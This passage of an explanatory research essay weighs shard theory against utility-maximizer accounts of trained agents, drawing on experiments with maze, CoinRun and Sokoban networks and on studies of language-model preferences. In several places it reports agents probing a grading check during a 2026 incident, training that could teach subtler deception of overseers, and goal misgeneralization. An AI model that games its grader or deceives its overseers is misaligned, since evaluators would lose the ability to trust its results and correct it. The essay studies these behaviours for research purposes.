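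The incident is good evidence that training can produce agents that pursue a result persistently through many steps, which both accounts predict. An agent with one utility function that favours high scores would investigate the grader. So would an agent whose training on graded tasks had strengthened a shard for passing checks, if the evaluation looked enough like those tasks to activate it. Any agent that completes a long task must keep its actions aimed at the same result, whatever it wants in other settings. Telling the accounts apart would require putting the same agents in settings without a grader, or with the usual signs of one but nothing to gain, and seeing whether they still pursued that result. Testing shard theory's claim about the origin of such behaviour would also require agents with different training.

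### Training agents to care about their actions

If training can make an agent care about outcomes, it might also make an agent care about its own actions. Another writer argued in 2026 that developers could train agents to have preferences over actions, and that such agents could be useful and safer. For example, suppose a trading program seeks only profit. A second agent gets one point for copying the program's choice when that choice is legal, or for making no trades when it is illegal. The second agent earns whatever profit the first program could earn legally. It maximizes a utility function, but no amount of profit gives it a reason to trade illegally.

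This resembles the function that counts how often an agent matches its policy, but here the developer chooses the function first and then trains the agent to fit it. The function's short rule about legality also gives a prediction about trades that nobody has offered yet.

This method takes at most roughly two training runs, one for the profit seeker and one for its law-abiding imitator. It doesn't protect anyone from a profit seeker that is dangerous before the second run begins. Another method, called MONA, rewards each step for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of the action, and ignores later rewards, so the agent has less reason to plan several steps ahead to corrupt its reward. Both methods need someone to judge actions, which is often harder than judging results. A trader learns its profit every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal.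 An overseer may also miss an agent's deception, and training on the overseer's judgements could then teach the agent to deceive more subtly.

In shard theory, a preference of this kind would be a shard that bids against certain actions. It isn't clear that this shard would survive when the agent reflects on its shards or builds a successor. An AI that wants more people to live has a reason to give its successor the same aim, but one that only objects to committing murder itself might build a successor that lacks the objection. People tend to think of responsibility more broadly, and someone who builds a robot to kill a friend is a bad friend even if the robot pulls the trigger. A shard against killing would work like that only if it became active while the agent was designing the robot, which may look very little like the situations in which training strengthened the shard.

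## Experiments on small networks whose workings can be inspected

Researchers can read every number inside a small neural network, change some of them and watch what the agent it controls does next. They have done this with an agent that looks for cheese in mazes and with agents that push boxes onto targets. The maze agent's choices vary with its surroundings, partly as shard theory predicted. The box-pushing agents plan towards a single result, but they choose between plans through a kind of competition rather than by calculating a total score for each.

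### Cheese near the corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to find a piece of cheese in a maze. Each network's input was a small image of the whole maze from above, and reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. During training the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner, so a network could do well by heading for either the cheese or the corner. The researchers then moved the cheese to see which of the two it had learned. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger suggested the idea for this task in 2019, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a rebuilt version of it.

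A network trained with the cheese exactly in the corner went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained networks with the cheese at a random spot in a square region around the corner, and varied the size of the region. The larger the region, the more often a network found cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but the networks kept some tendency to go to the corner until the region was quite large.

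These networks were trained differently, so comparing them can test shard theory's claim about where shards come from. What the agents pursued did depend on where they had found cheese before. That fits shard theory, but a defender of the older account can say that each training run produced a different utility function. The agents' lasting tendency to head for the corner is a little harder to explain this way, because when the region is five squares wide, the corner square rarely contains the cheese and going there earns no reward in itself.

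In another task, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying. Reward seems to have strengthened key-gathering because gathering keys used to lead to reward. But a utility function that assigns value to keys would describe this agent just as well.

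A third task shows a gap in shard theory. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem about 89 per cent of the time. The gem and the red line each resembled the original target in one respect, and the theory doesn't determine which resemblance matters more.

### Predicting when the agent goes for the cheese

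Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the network trained with the cheese always in a region five squares wide. It has 3.5 million adjustable weights and no memory of earlier steps. They ran it in 10,000 mazes with the cheese anywhere, and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside that region and the route to it split from the route to the corner. They called the square where the routes split the decision square.

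The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes. In most of the others it seems to have headed for the top right, though in some it went to neither place. monte m, from the same project, plotted the network's success against the position of the cheese. The network always succeeded when the cheese was inside the region used in training. Outside that region, its success varied clearly, but not linearly, with the cheese's position.

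To see whether the choice depended on the maze, Mini and colleagues used logistic regression, a method that finds the weights on a set of measurements that best predict a yes-or-no result. Three measurements had stable effects. The network was more likely to reach the cheese when:

- the cheese was close to the corner in a straight line
- the path from the decision square to the cheese was short
- the cheese was close to the decision square in a straight line, ignoring walls

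| Measurements used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always predicting "reaches the cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| All but cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| All but path length | 81.9% |
| All but straight line to the cheese | 81.7% |

The effect of path length is well supported. When the researchers edited a maze to lengthen the path while keeping the two straight-line distances the same, the network became far less likely to go for the cheese. The evidence for the third effect, that of straight-line distance to the cheese, is weaker. This distance is highly correlated with path length (0.886), so their effects are hard to separate. On a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving it out did not reduce accuracy. Mini and colleagues also looked at thirteen networks trained with regions of different sizes. A longer path made the network less likely to go for the cheese in all thirteen,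 while a longer straight-line distance made it less likely in nine, made no difference in three, and made it more likely in one.

The third effect still matters because Turner, who supervised the project, proposed looking for it before the work began. In training, the network had usually turned off towards cheese that was only a few squares away in the image. If those turns had strengthened a cheese shard, the shard should be more active when the cheese looks close, even if a wall is in between. An earlier account of the work, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, counts this as a successful prediction, though the data support it only weakly. Shard theory had also led the researchers to expect that the network would prefer the cheese more when the decision square was near the corner, which the data don't support. Their first regression showed the reverse, and they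 later attributed that result to the statistics.

### Why the straight line matters

Suppose the network assigns a value C to the cheese and K to the corner, and values each less by a factor δ for every step it takes to get there. If the cheese is d steps away and the corner k steps away, it should choose the cheese when

δᵈ × C > δᵏ × K

Distance enters this rule only as path length. For example, let both values be 1 and let δ be 0.9, with the cheese 10 steps away and the corner 15. The cheese is then worth 0.35 and the corner 0.21. These numbers are the same whether the cheese is two squares away behind a wall or ten squares away down a straight corridor. An agent that follows the rule should go for the cheese in both mazes, and if it sometimes makes random mistakes, it should make them equally often in both. A network that goes for the cheese more often when the cheese is just behind the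 wall isn't following this rule.

A large enough utility function can fit any choice, so a defender could let the value of the cheese fall with its straight-line distance. This version is a serious competitor because it needs only one more number and makes predictions about new mazes. But if the distance is measured from the agent's current position, the agent may waver. Suppose the cheese is behind a wall and the path to it starts by leading away. After five steps the cheese is worth less to the agent, so it turns back towards the corner, but at the decision square the cheese is attractive again. If the distance is measured once, at the decision square, the agent won't waver, but its utility function then depends on where it has been as well as on what it gets. The regressions can't show whether the network wavers, because they used measurements from only one square in each maze.

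The effect could also arise because the network, which has to work out path lengths from an image, underestimates the distance to cheese behind a wall. A fixed utility function combined with this error would produce the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that behaviour alone can't distinguish these explanations, but researchers could look inside the network for an estimate of path length and check whether it is too low when the cheese is behind a wall.

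The strongest of the three effects, that of the distance between the cheese and the corner, is easier to reconcile with a fixed utility function. The researchers themselves suggested one in which the agent gets more value at each step the closer it is to the corner, cheese adds a fixed amount, and later value counts for less. They also supposed that the agent doesn't know eating the cheese ends the game. Such an agent would readily fetch cheese near the corner but be reluctant to cross the maze for it. The researchers doubted that this function would fit the data but hadn't tested it.

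### Channels that track the cheese

A network of this kind processes an image in layers. Each layer produces a stack of grids, called channels. Each number in a grid is called an activation and corresponds roughly to a place in the maze. About halfway through, the maze network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 in total. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese and found that the high activations in eleven of these channels followed it.

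They then ran the network in one maze while replacing the activations in these channels with their activations from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. In 200 mazes, the replacement changed the network's most likely action at the decision square 11 per cent of the time when the cheese was in the same place, and 40 per cent of the time when it wasn't. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's position, along with something else.

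The researchers could also steer the agent by setting a single activation in one channel to a high value, after which it often walked to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step along the direct path to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. This is only partial control, since at 0.695 a step the agent has about a 3 per cent chance of taking ten correct steps in a row, though it may wander off and still arrive. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. It was harder to steer the agent towards targets far from the route to the top-right corner.

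In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded the activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it while the agent moved through the maze made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese in most of the 100 mazes they tried. Adding it had no effect. They made a similar vector for the corner by changing the maze so that the agent could get further into the top right. Adding this vector drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't drive the agent away. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, they got both effects.

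Mini and colleagues describe the cheese channels as representing a goal. One reader asked why the channels couldn't just represent a belief about where the cheese is, and the other results support that interpretation. Subtracting the cheese vector often had exactly the same effect as removing the cheese from the image, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. An agent that maximizes a utility function also has to know where the cheese is, and giving it a false belief about the location could send it to the wrong place. So the steering experiments show one thing the agent's choice depends on, but they don't favour shards over a utility function.

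Being able to combine the two vectors is slightly better evidence for shards, because it suggests that the network handles the cheese and the corner in partly separate ways. But a maximizer could also process them separately before comparing them. Tracing that comparison from start to finish would help distinguish the accounts, but none of these studies did this. A follow-up, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, looked at the last convolutional layer and found many channels that each stood for a direction, such as "go up". When the cheese was outside the region used in training, these channels often pointed the way to the top right rather than to the cheese. This suggests that the network often selects a destination before that layer.

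### A score that the agent doesn't follow

One of the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained contains a part that scores situations on a single scale. The agent played CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. The training method uses two outputs, an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. It uses the critic's estimates to help determine which of the actor's actions to strengthen. Someone looking for a utility function inside this agent might reasonably start with the critic.

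The critic gave high scores to positions near the end wall, and whether there was a coin made no noticeable difference. The researchers then changed the wall so that the character could pass through it. The character kept running right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. If the actor had been following the critic's scores, the character would have stopped at the wall, where the score was highest. An investigator who finds a scoring mechanism inside a network therefore still has to show that the network's actions depend on it.

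The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, but neither had learned to value the coin. In training, either habit was enough to get the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go to it.

### Plans inside a box-pushing agent

One critic of the maze study thought the network was too weak to show how smarter agents decide, and predicted that treating agents as maximizers would work better as the agents' performance improved. Sokoban, a puzzle game, offers a partial test because it requires much more foresight than the maze. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled room and can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

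Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied DRC, a network that plays Sokoban well. Its designers hadn't given it a simulator of the game or a search procedure, but it does several rounds of internal computation before each move. Bush and colleagues guessed that if DRC planned, it would represent two things for each square: the direction, if any, in which it would next push a box off the square, and the direction from which it would next step onto the square.

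They looked for this information with linear probes. A probe multiplies each activation at a square by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and uses the totals to predict one of these facts. After training on 3,000 games, the probes predicted the agent's future moves far better than similar probes that saw only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they changed when one turned out to be blocked. When the agent had to wait for five moves at the start, the arrows matched its later moves more closely, which suggests that it had used the time to improve its plan.

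A probe can also pick up information that the network contains but doesn't use. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the activations while the agent played. On the short route they added the pattern the probe associated with "never", and at the start of the long route they added the pattern for the appropriate direction. When they did this in the last of the network's three main layers, the agent solved the level by walking the long way in 98.8 per cent of cases, and by pushing a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random patterns of similar size had the same effect in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. In the successful cases the agent still put every box on a target, so its aim had stayed the same even though it took a longer route.

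In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read such plans without probes. They studied a separately trained DRC network with 96 channels. In many of these channels, a high activation at a square means the agent will move, or push a box, in a particular direction from there. They classed 59 channels as carrying the plan. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

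They also worked out much of how the plan forms. The network marks the squares next to boxes and targets, and its weights then extend each route one square at a time, usually straight ahead. Where a route runs into a wall, negative activations appear and spread back along it, erasing the last few steps so that another route can replace them. When two routes involve different pushes from the same square, each suppresses the other, and soon only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers deleted the weights responsible for this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

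The same machinery works in unfamiliar settings. Bush and colleagues' agent changed its plan when walls appeared or disappeared in the middle of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent, trained on 10-by-10 boards, could solve some larger ones. It failed on zigzag puzzles more than 15 squares wide because the activations faded along the long routes, but after the researchers multiplied some of its weights by 1.2, it could solve them up to 25 squares wide. So this agent is goal-directed, and a simple utility function that gives higher value to boxes on targets predicts most of what it does.

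### Whether the planner scores its plans

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations in the path channels work somewhat like a value function, which estimates how good each action is in each situation. Targets produce positive numbers, obstacles produce negative ones, and the agent generally takes the option with the higher number. They therefore call the network a mesa-optimizer, a system produced by training that pursues a goal through its own internal search.

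But these numbers don't measure what training rewarded. Training deducted 0.1 points for each move, so a plan with more moves should get a lower score. The network usually takes the shorter route, but the researchers found that it does so because a shorter route usually connects first.

They confirmed this in a level where a box could reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. They filled in all but two squares of each route in the network's activations. The network chose the longer route, even though the six extra squares would lose it at least 0.6 points. When they left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter one, it chose the shorter one. An agent that added up the points each finished plan would lose would have chosen the shorter route both times.

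So an observer could predict this agent well by assuming that it wants to get boxes onto targets in as few moves as possible, although the researchers found nothing inside it that compares finished plans in this way. Its preference for short routes comes from how fast plans spread through the network. The network also has a critic, and Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that it estimates future reward by counting the active squares in the path channels. That would give a single number for a plan, but the competition between routes doesn't use it.

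This competition is much like the bidding that shard theory describes, since partly separate computations favor different actions and the strongest prevails. But here every computation promotes the same result. In the example of the baby and the juice, they resemble rival routes to one pouch rather than a juice shard competing with a friendship shard. A network can therefore choose by something like bidding and still have only one goal.

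Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main structures in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the mechanism isn't an accident of one training run. But all five networks had the same design, and a different kind of network might solve the game in another way. They couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels in the network they studied most closely. They also couldn't explain why it sometimes switches between boxes halfway through a plan, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan it picks.

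The maze and Sokoban networks are small, and each plays a single game. The maze network has conflicting aims, but the experiments don't show that it plans, while the Sokoban networks plan but have only one aim. Researchers could study planning and conflicting aims together by training a Sokoban agent in rooms where the targets are always near one corner, and then moving the targets. If the agent was drawn to both the targets and the corner, they could trace the two sets of plans through its channels and see whether it compares the two results on one scale or follows whichever plan connects first.

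## Tests of consistent preferences in language models

Tracing a comparison from start to finish is much harder in a large language model than in a maze agent, so researchers mostly study language models' preferences by asking the models to choose between options. In several studies, a single utility function closely fits a model's answers, but an agent made of shards would give equally consistent answers if every question came in the same context. Experiments that change the context, or that compare a model's answers with its behaviour while it works, distinguish the two accounts better.

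### Five hundred outcomes on one scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They gave a language model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it preferred, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually repeated each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. They tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

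A language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Mazeika and colleagues therefore used a random-utility model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a quantity that varies from one occasion to the next. In their version, the utility of outcome x has a normal distribution with mean μx and variance σx², and the probability that the language model prefers x to y is

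P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 1 and a horse has an average utility of 0. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the language model should pick the kayak about 92 per cent of the time. If both are 1, it should pick the kayak only 76 per cent of the time.

The formula has to use 1,000 numbers to account for the choices in all 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues fitted those numbers to a sample of pairs and used them to predict choices in other pairs. The predictions became steadily more accurate as the language models became larger and more capable.

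Another test was for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. In the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent.

A ranking without cycles doesn't guarantee that the agent values a gamble at its expected utility. Rhoda, from the earlier example, ranks gambles consistently but gives extra weight to their worst results. To test whether models value gambles at their expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The gap was smaller in more capable models, including when a model had to supply the probabilities itself, as when it compared "a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028" with victories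 by particular candidates.

Mazeika and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the utilities from a model's activations as it read a single description of an outcome. In the largest models, the probes predicted the model's preferences almost as accurately as the fitted utilities did. So a large model's activations contain information about how it will rank an outcome, but these probes can't show that the model uses it when choosing.

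Finally, they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

### Why shards could pass the same test

In the formula for the two-shard agent, the context affects an option's score only through the shards' activations. If every question comes in the same context, the activations are constant and each outcome has one fixed score. The agent with a juice shard and a friend shard would therefore rank any number of outcomes without a cycle if it were always questioned in the kitchen. If each shard also values a lottery at the average value of its prizes, the agent's total score does too. A utility function that fits well over a list of outcomes is therefore evidence that the agent has a stable ranking in that context, but not that a single mechanism produces the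 ranking.

The low rate of cycles in the largest models does count against one kind of shard agent, in which different pairs of options activate different shards. This might happen because the descriptions of the options are part of the context. Such an agent might compare a horse with a kayak by price, a laptop with a horse by usefulness, and a kayak with a laptop by fun. It could then prefer the horse to the kayak, the laptop to the horse, and the kayak to the laptop.

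A consistent ranking at one moment also does not guarantee consistency over time. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and other sums later. Its choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which a sum's value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Suppose an agent values a delayed sum at amount/(1 + 0.1t), where t is the delay in months. Then $1,500 in a year is worth about $682 to it, so it takes $1,000 now. If both payments are five years further away, the $1,500 is worth about $183 and the $1,000 about $143, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger sum. If it can reconsider after five years, it will switch to the $1,000. Its choices at any one moment may still all fit one utility function over dated payments.

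### Option order, wording and the neutral answer

When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option came first. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, regardless of order. They interpret always picking the first option as GPT-4o's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. Their evidence is that the random-utility model fits much better when they average the answers over both orders, which counts always picking the first option as an even split.

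A habit of favouring the first option would produce the same answers. Suppose GPT-4o values the car at $3,500 and treats coming first as worth an extra $2,000. It will then pick whichever option comes first if the alternative to the car is $3,000, the money if it is $10,000, and the car if it is $1,000, although it is never indifferent between the car and the money. Averaging over both orders removes this habit from the data before anyone fits a utility function. The result describes the model's average preferences, and in close cases a single answer may depend more on the order than on those preferences.

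A preference for the first option is also only weak evidence for shards. Order is a cue unrelated to the outcomes, but in this example it adds the same bonus to whichever option comes first and leaves the values of the car and the money unchanged. Activating a shard would change how much the agent wants one outcome compared with another.

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether other superficial changes affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabeled the options, rephrased the questions, and placed them after long software logs. The utilities remained highly correlated. The logs are the most interesting case for shard theory because they resemble a coding task and might have activated different shards.

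High correlations can hide many reversals, however, when the outcomes vary widely in value, from kayaks to asteroid impacts. Suppose the outcomes' underlying utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each question format adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The utilities from two formats will have a correlation of about 0.96. But if two outcomes have underlying utilities that differ by only 0.1, the formats will disagree about which is better nearly half the time.

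That may explain why Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found so much instability. They asked five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large) questions from international opinion surveys. Listing the answers in reverse order, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between different countries' average answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

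Khan and colleagues also had models compare job applicants' cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models' preferences changed when they were asked to give reasons before the rating. On some values, their preferences also changed when the prompt called the model a career coach instead of a hiring manager. The change with role looks more like an effect of shards, but a role also specifies whose preferences the model should express, so a model whose only goal is to follow instructions would change its answer too.

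In the best-known result from *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from forced choices that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues challenged this result by asking GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on two rating scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale that included that option.

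Indifference alone doesn't explain both results. Khan and colleagues showed the model every pair in both orders, so an indifferent model should have rated all the countries roughly equally even without a neutral answer. GPT-4o seems to have some tendency to rank the countries, but it doesn't express that ranking when it can decline to. A neutral answer might have activated a shard that training strengthened by rewarding impartial answers. Or GPT-4o might have one utility function that gives a small weight to nationality and a larger one to appearing fair. The two scales offer different choices because choosing "no preference" also affects how the answer looks.

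Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, report a similar mix of consistent and inconsistent preferences. They asked twelve language models to divide money between investments. All twelve were averse to risk, to different degrees, and they rejected options that were worse than another option in every respect. But their preferences changed across equivalent versions of the task. They also violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the relative odds of choosing x or y don't depend on what else is available.

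This second failure is informative because language models choose words by softmax, which makes the odds of x against y equal to e raised to the power of the difference between their scores. If the scores are fixed, adding a third option doesn't change these odds. So if the odds do change from prompt to prompt, a fixed set of scores can't be producing the choices. The scores must depend on something else in the prompt, as they do in the shard formula, but that dependence might have nothing to do with past reinforcement.

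### Random errors and shifts that follow a cue

A model can be inconsistent without responding to any cue at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated models' errors into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues use the term "error-incoherence" for the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time also has an average squared error of 4, but its average answer is correct, so the error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1. The researchers mostly used versions of this calculation suited to multiple-choice questions and tests of computer code.

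Error-incoherence differs from incoherence in the sense of making choices that defeat one another. The agent that trades dogs for diamonds and back loses two of each every time, so it fails by its own standards, but its error-incoherence is 0.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors. This was not only because difficult questions take longer. When the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half had more random errors despite similar accuracy.

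Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random than smaller models' on easy questions but at least as random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. When several answers to the same question were averaged, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as statistical theory predicts.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems' failures at complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of an unintended goal. They acknowledge that their tasks had clear targets, and that systematic error might dominate if developers trained a model on a badly specified objective. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, agents kept pursuing information about a grading check, which is hard to describe as random error.

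Random error doesn't favour either shards or a utility function. An agent that scores outcomes with one utility function but makes small random mistakes in the calculation will sometimes give different answers to the same question, and so will the two-shard agent if it chooses by softmax. Systematic error doesn't favour either account, because a false belief can make both kinds of agent give the same wrong answer every time.

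Changes that follow a cue are different, and one can separate them from random variation if one records the context:

total variance = average variance within contexts + variance of the averages between contexts

Suppose an agent spends half its time in the kitchen and half in the garden. We write 1 when it drinks juice and 0 when it visits its friend. The table compares the two-shard agent, which always picks juice in the kitchen and its friend in the garden, with an agent that chooses by tossing a coin in both places.

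| Agent | Total variance | Within rooms | Between rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two shards | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Someone who doesn't know which room the agent is in will find both agents equally unpredictable. Only the variance between rooms bears on shard theory, because it measures how much the agent's choices depend on the cue. For the science and general-knowledge questions, Hägele and colleagues put different worked examples in the prompt for each attempt and counted any resulting differences as variance. Some of that variance may therefore have come from cues in the examples. To check, one could give a model each set of examples many times and compare its average answers between sets.

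### Choices that lead to work

Most of the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, such as receiving a kayak, are hypothetical and have no consequences for the model. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) tries to get closer to real behaviour by comparing the principles that models state with their choices in detailed scenarios. For example, a model might first say whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five, and then decide whether to divert a trolley. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the trolley is hypothetical too. In their experiments, a model chose between two tasks and then had to begin the one it picked.

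Wang and colleagues tested 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, the models chose between doing a set number of items and doing twice as many. They generally chose the smaller number more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. In a second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, and all 20 avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. In a third, they chose between tasks from different occupations and generally preferred technical work to work in real estate.

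Cycles were rarer in more capable models' choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 across the 20 models. This result, from newer models and choices that had consequences, supports Mazeika and colleagues' finding. But part of the trend depends on option order. Six models favoured one position so strongly that they would choose the question in that position at least about 76 per cent of the time when both questions were equally attractive. Without these models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. For the occupational tasks, the correlation was only −0.25 after excluding the models with strong position biases, which could easily be due to chance.

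The source of intransitive choices matters when comparing the shard and utility-function accounts, because an agent with one stable ranking and a habit of picking the first option could choose intransitively without having any shards. Wang and colleagues think it shouldn't matter whether such choices come from option order or from inconsistent wants, since they are incoherent either way.

Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. Developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks, yet the models avoid them, and nothing obvious in training would make a model dislike real estate. If that is right, the preferences would be hard for shard theory to explain, since it traces what an agent wants to what training strengthened. But Wang and colleagues couldn't compare the models with versions that had only learned to predict text, so the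 preferences may come from that earlier stage.

Choosing a task and working hard at it may also involve different preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the forced-choice method with seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The models chose between outcomes that included policies and numbers of lives saved in different groups. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-out choices.

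Zhou and Ackerman then asked the same models for essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. Each prompt told the model that its entry was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if it won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models picked the better of the two entries without knowing which outcome each prompt had offered. The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt.

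| First prompt compared with second | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model prefers, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, or none | 76.8% |
| Model called "world-class", or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no sponsor | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. An appeal for effort improved the models' work, so they weren't already doing their best. A defender of a single utility function could reply that the models didn't believe the story about the sponsor. The last result makes that reply less convincing, since a harmful outcome did affect the work. But the harmful words may have acted as a warning whether or not the models believed the story.

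Shard theory can explain the gap if a request to compare outcomes activates influences that a writing task doesn't. But a system might also have learned how people answer such comparisons without wanting any of the outcomes. According to Zhou and Ackerman, an earlier study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences did match their donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A preference may therefore affect what a model recommends without affecting how well it performs a task.

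*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers and actions more directly. It fits preferences to models' answers and uses them to predict the same models' choices in games. The preferences concern the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality, and the effect on the environment. The comparison uses only the last round, when there are no later decisions to plan for, so a lack of foresight can't explain a mismatch. The most consistent mismatch concerned the model's own monetary payoff.

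A single utility function over these four things should give the same weights in both settings. A defender of the utility-function account could reply that money in a game isn't the same outcome as money in a question. This reply would be more persuasive if a short rule for the difference also predicted the model's choices in a new game.

### Changing the cue and keeping the outcomes

The best cues for testing shard theory change neither the outcomes nor what the model should believe about them, and aren't instructions. An appeal for effort doesn't meet these conditions, because a model that wants to please its user has a good reason to respond to it.

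*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) comes closer. In its experiments, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B chose between options in two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, after being told that one Tenit was worth exactly one Tanas. In one experiment, one version of the prompt stated that people preferred 28 Tanas to 26 Tenits, and another swapped the currencies. Anyone would rather have 28 than 26 equally valuable coins, so neither statement showed which currency people liked. Yet changing only such cues about people's choices shifted the models' own choices.

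The models' choices are some evidence for learned influences that respond to familiar signs, such as a report of what other people prefer. The models could also have wrongly inferred that Tanas must be better in some unstated way. A fixed utility function combined with that mistake would produce the same choices.

Asking for the model's beliefs separately can help with this problem. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a design in which a model first estimates the probability of an event and then decides whether to act as if it will happen. The decision is presented in three forms that an expected utility maximizer would treat alike. The first is an instruction to act if the probability is above a third. The second is a statement that failing to act when the event happens is twice as bad as acting when it doesn't. If the event has probability p, acting is then better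 when 2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3. The third is a bet at two to one.

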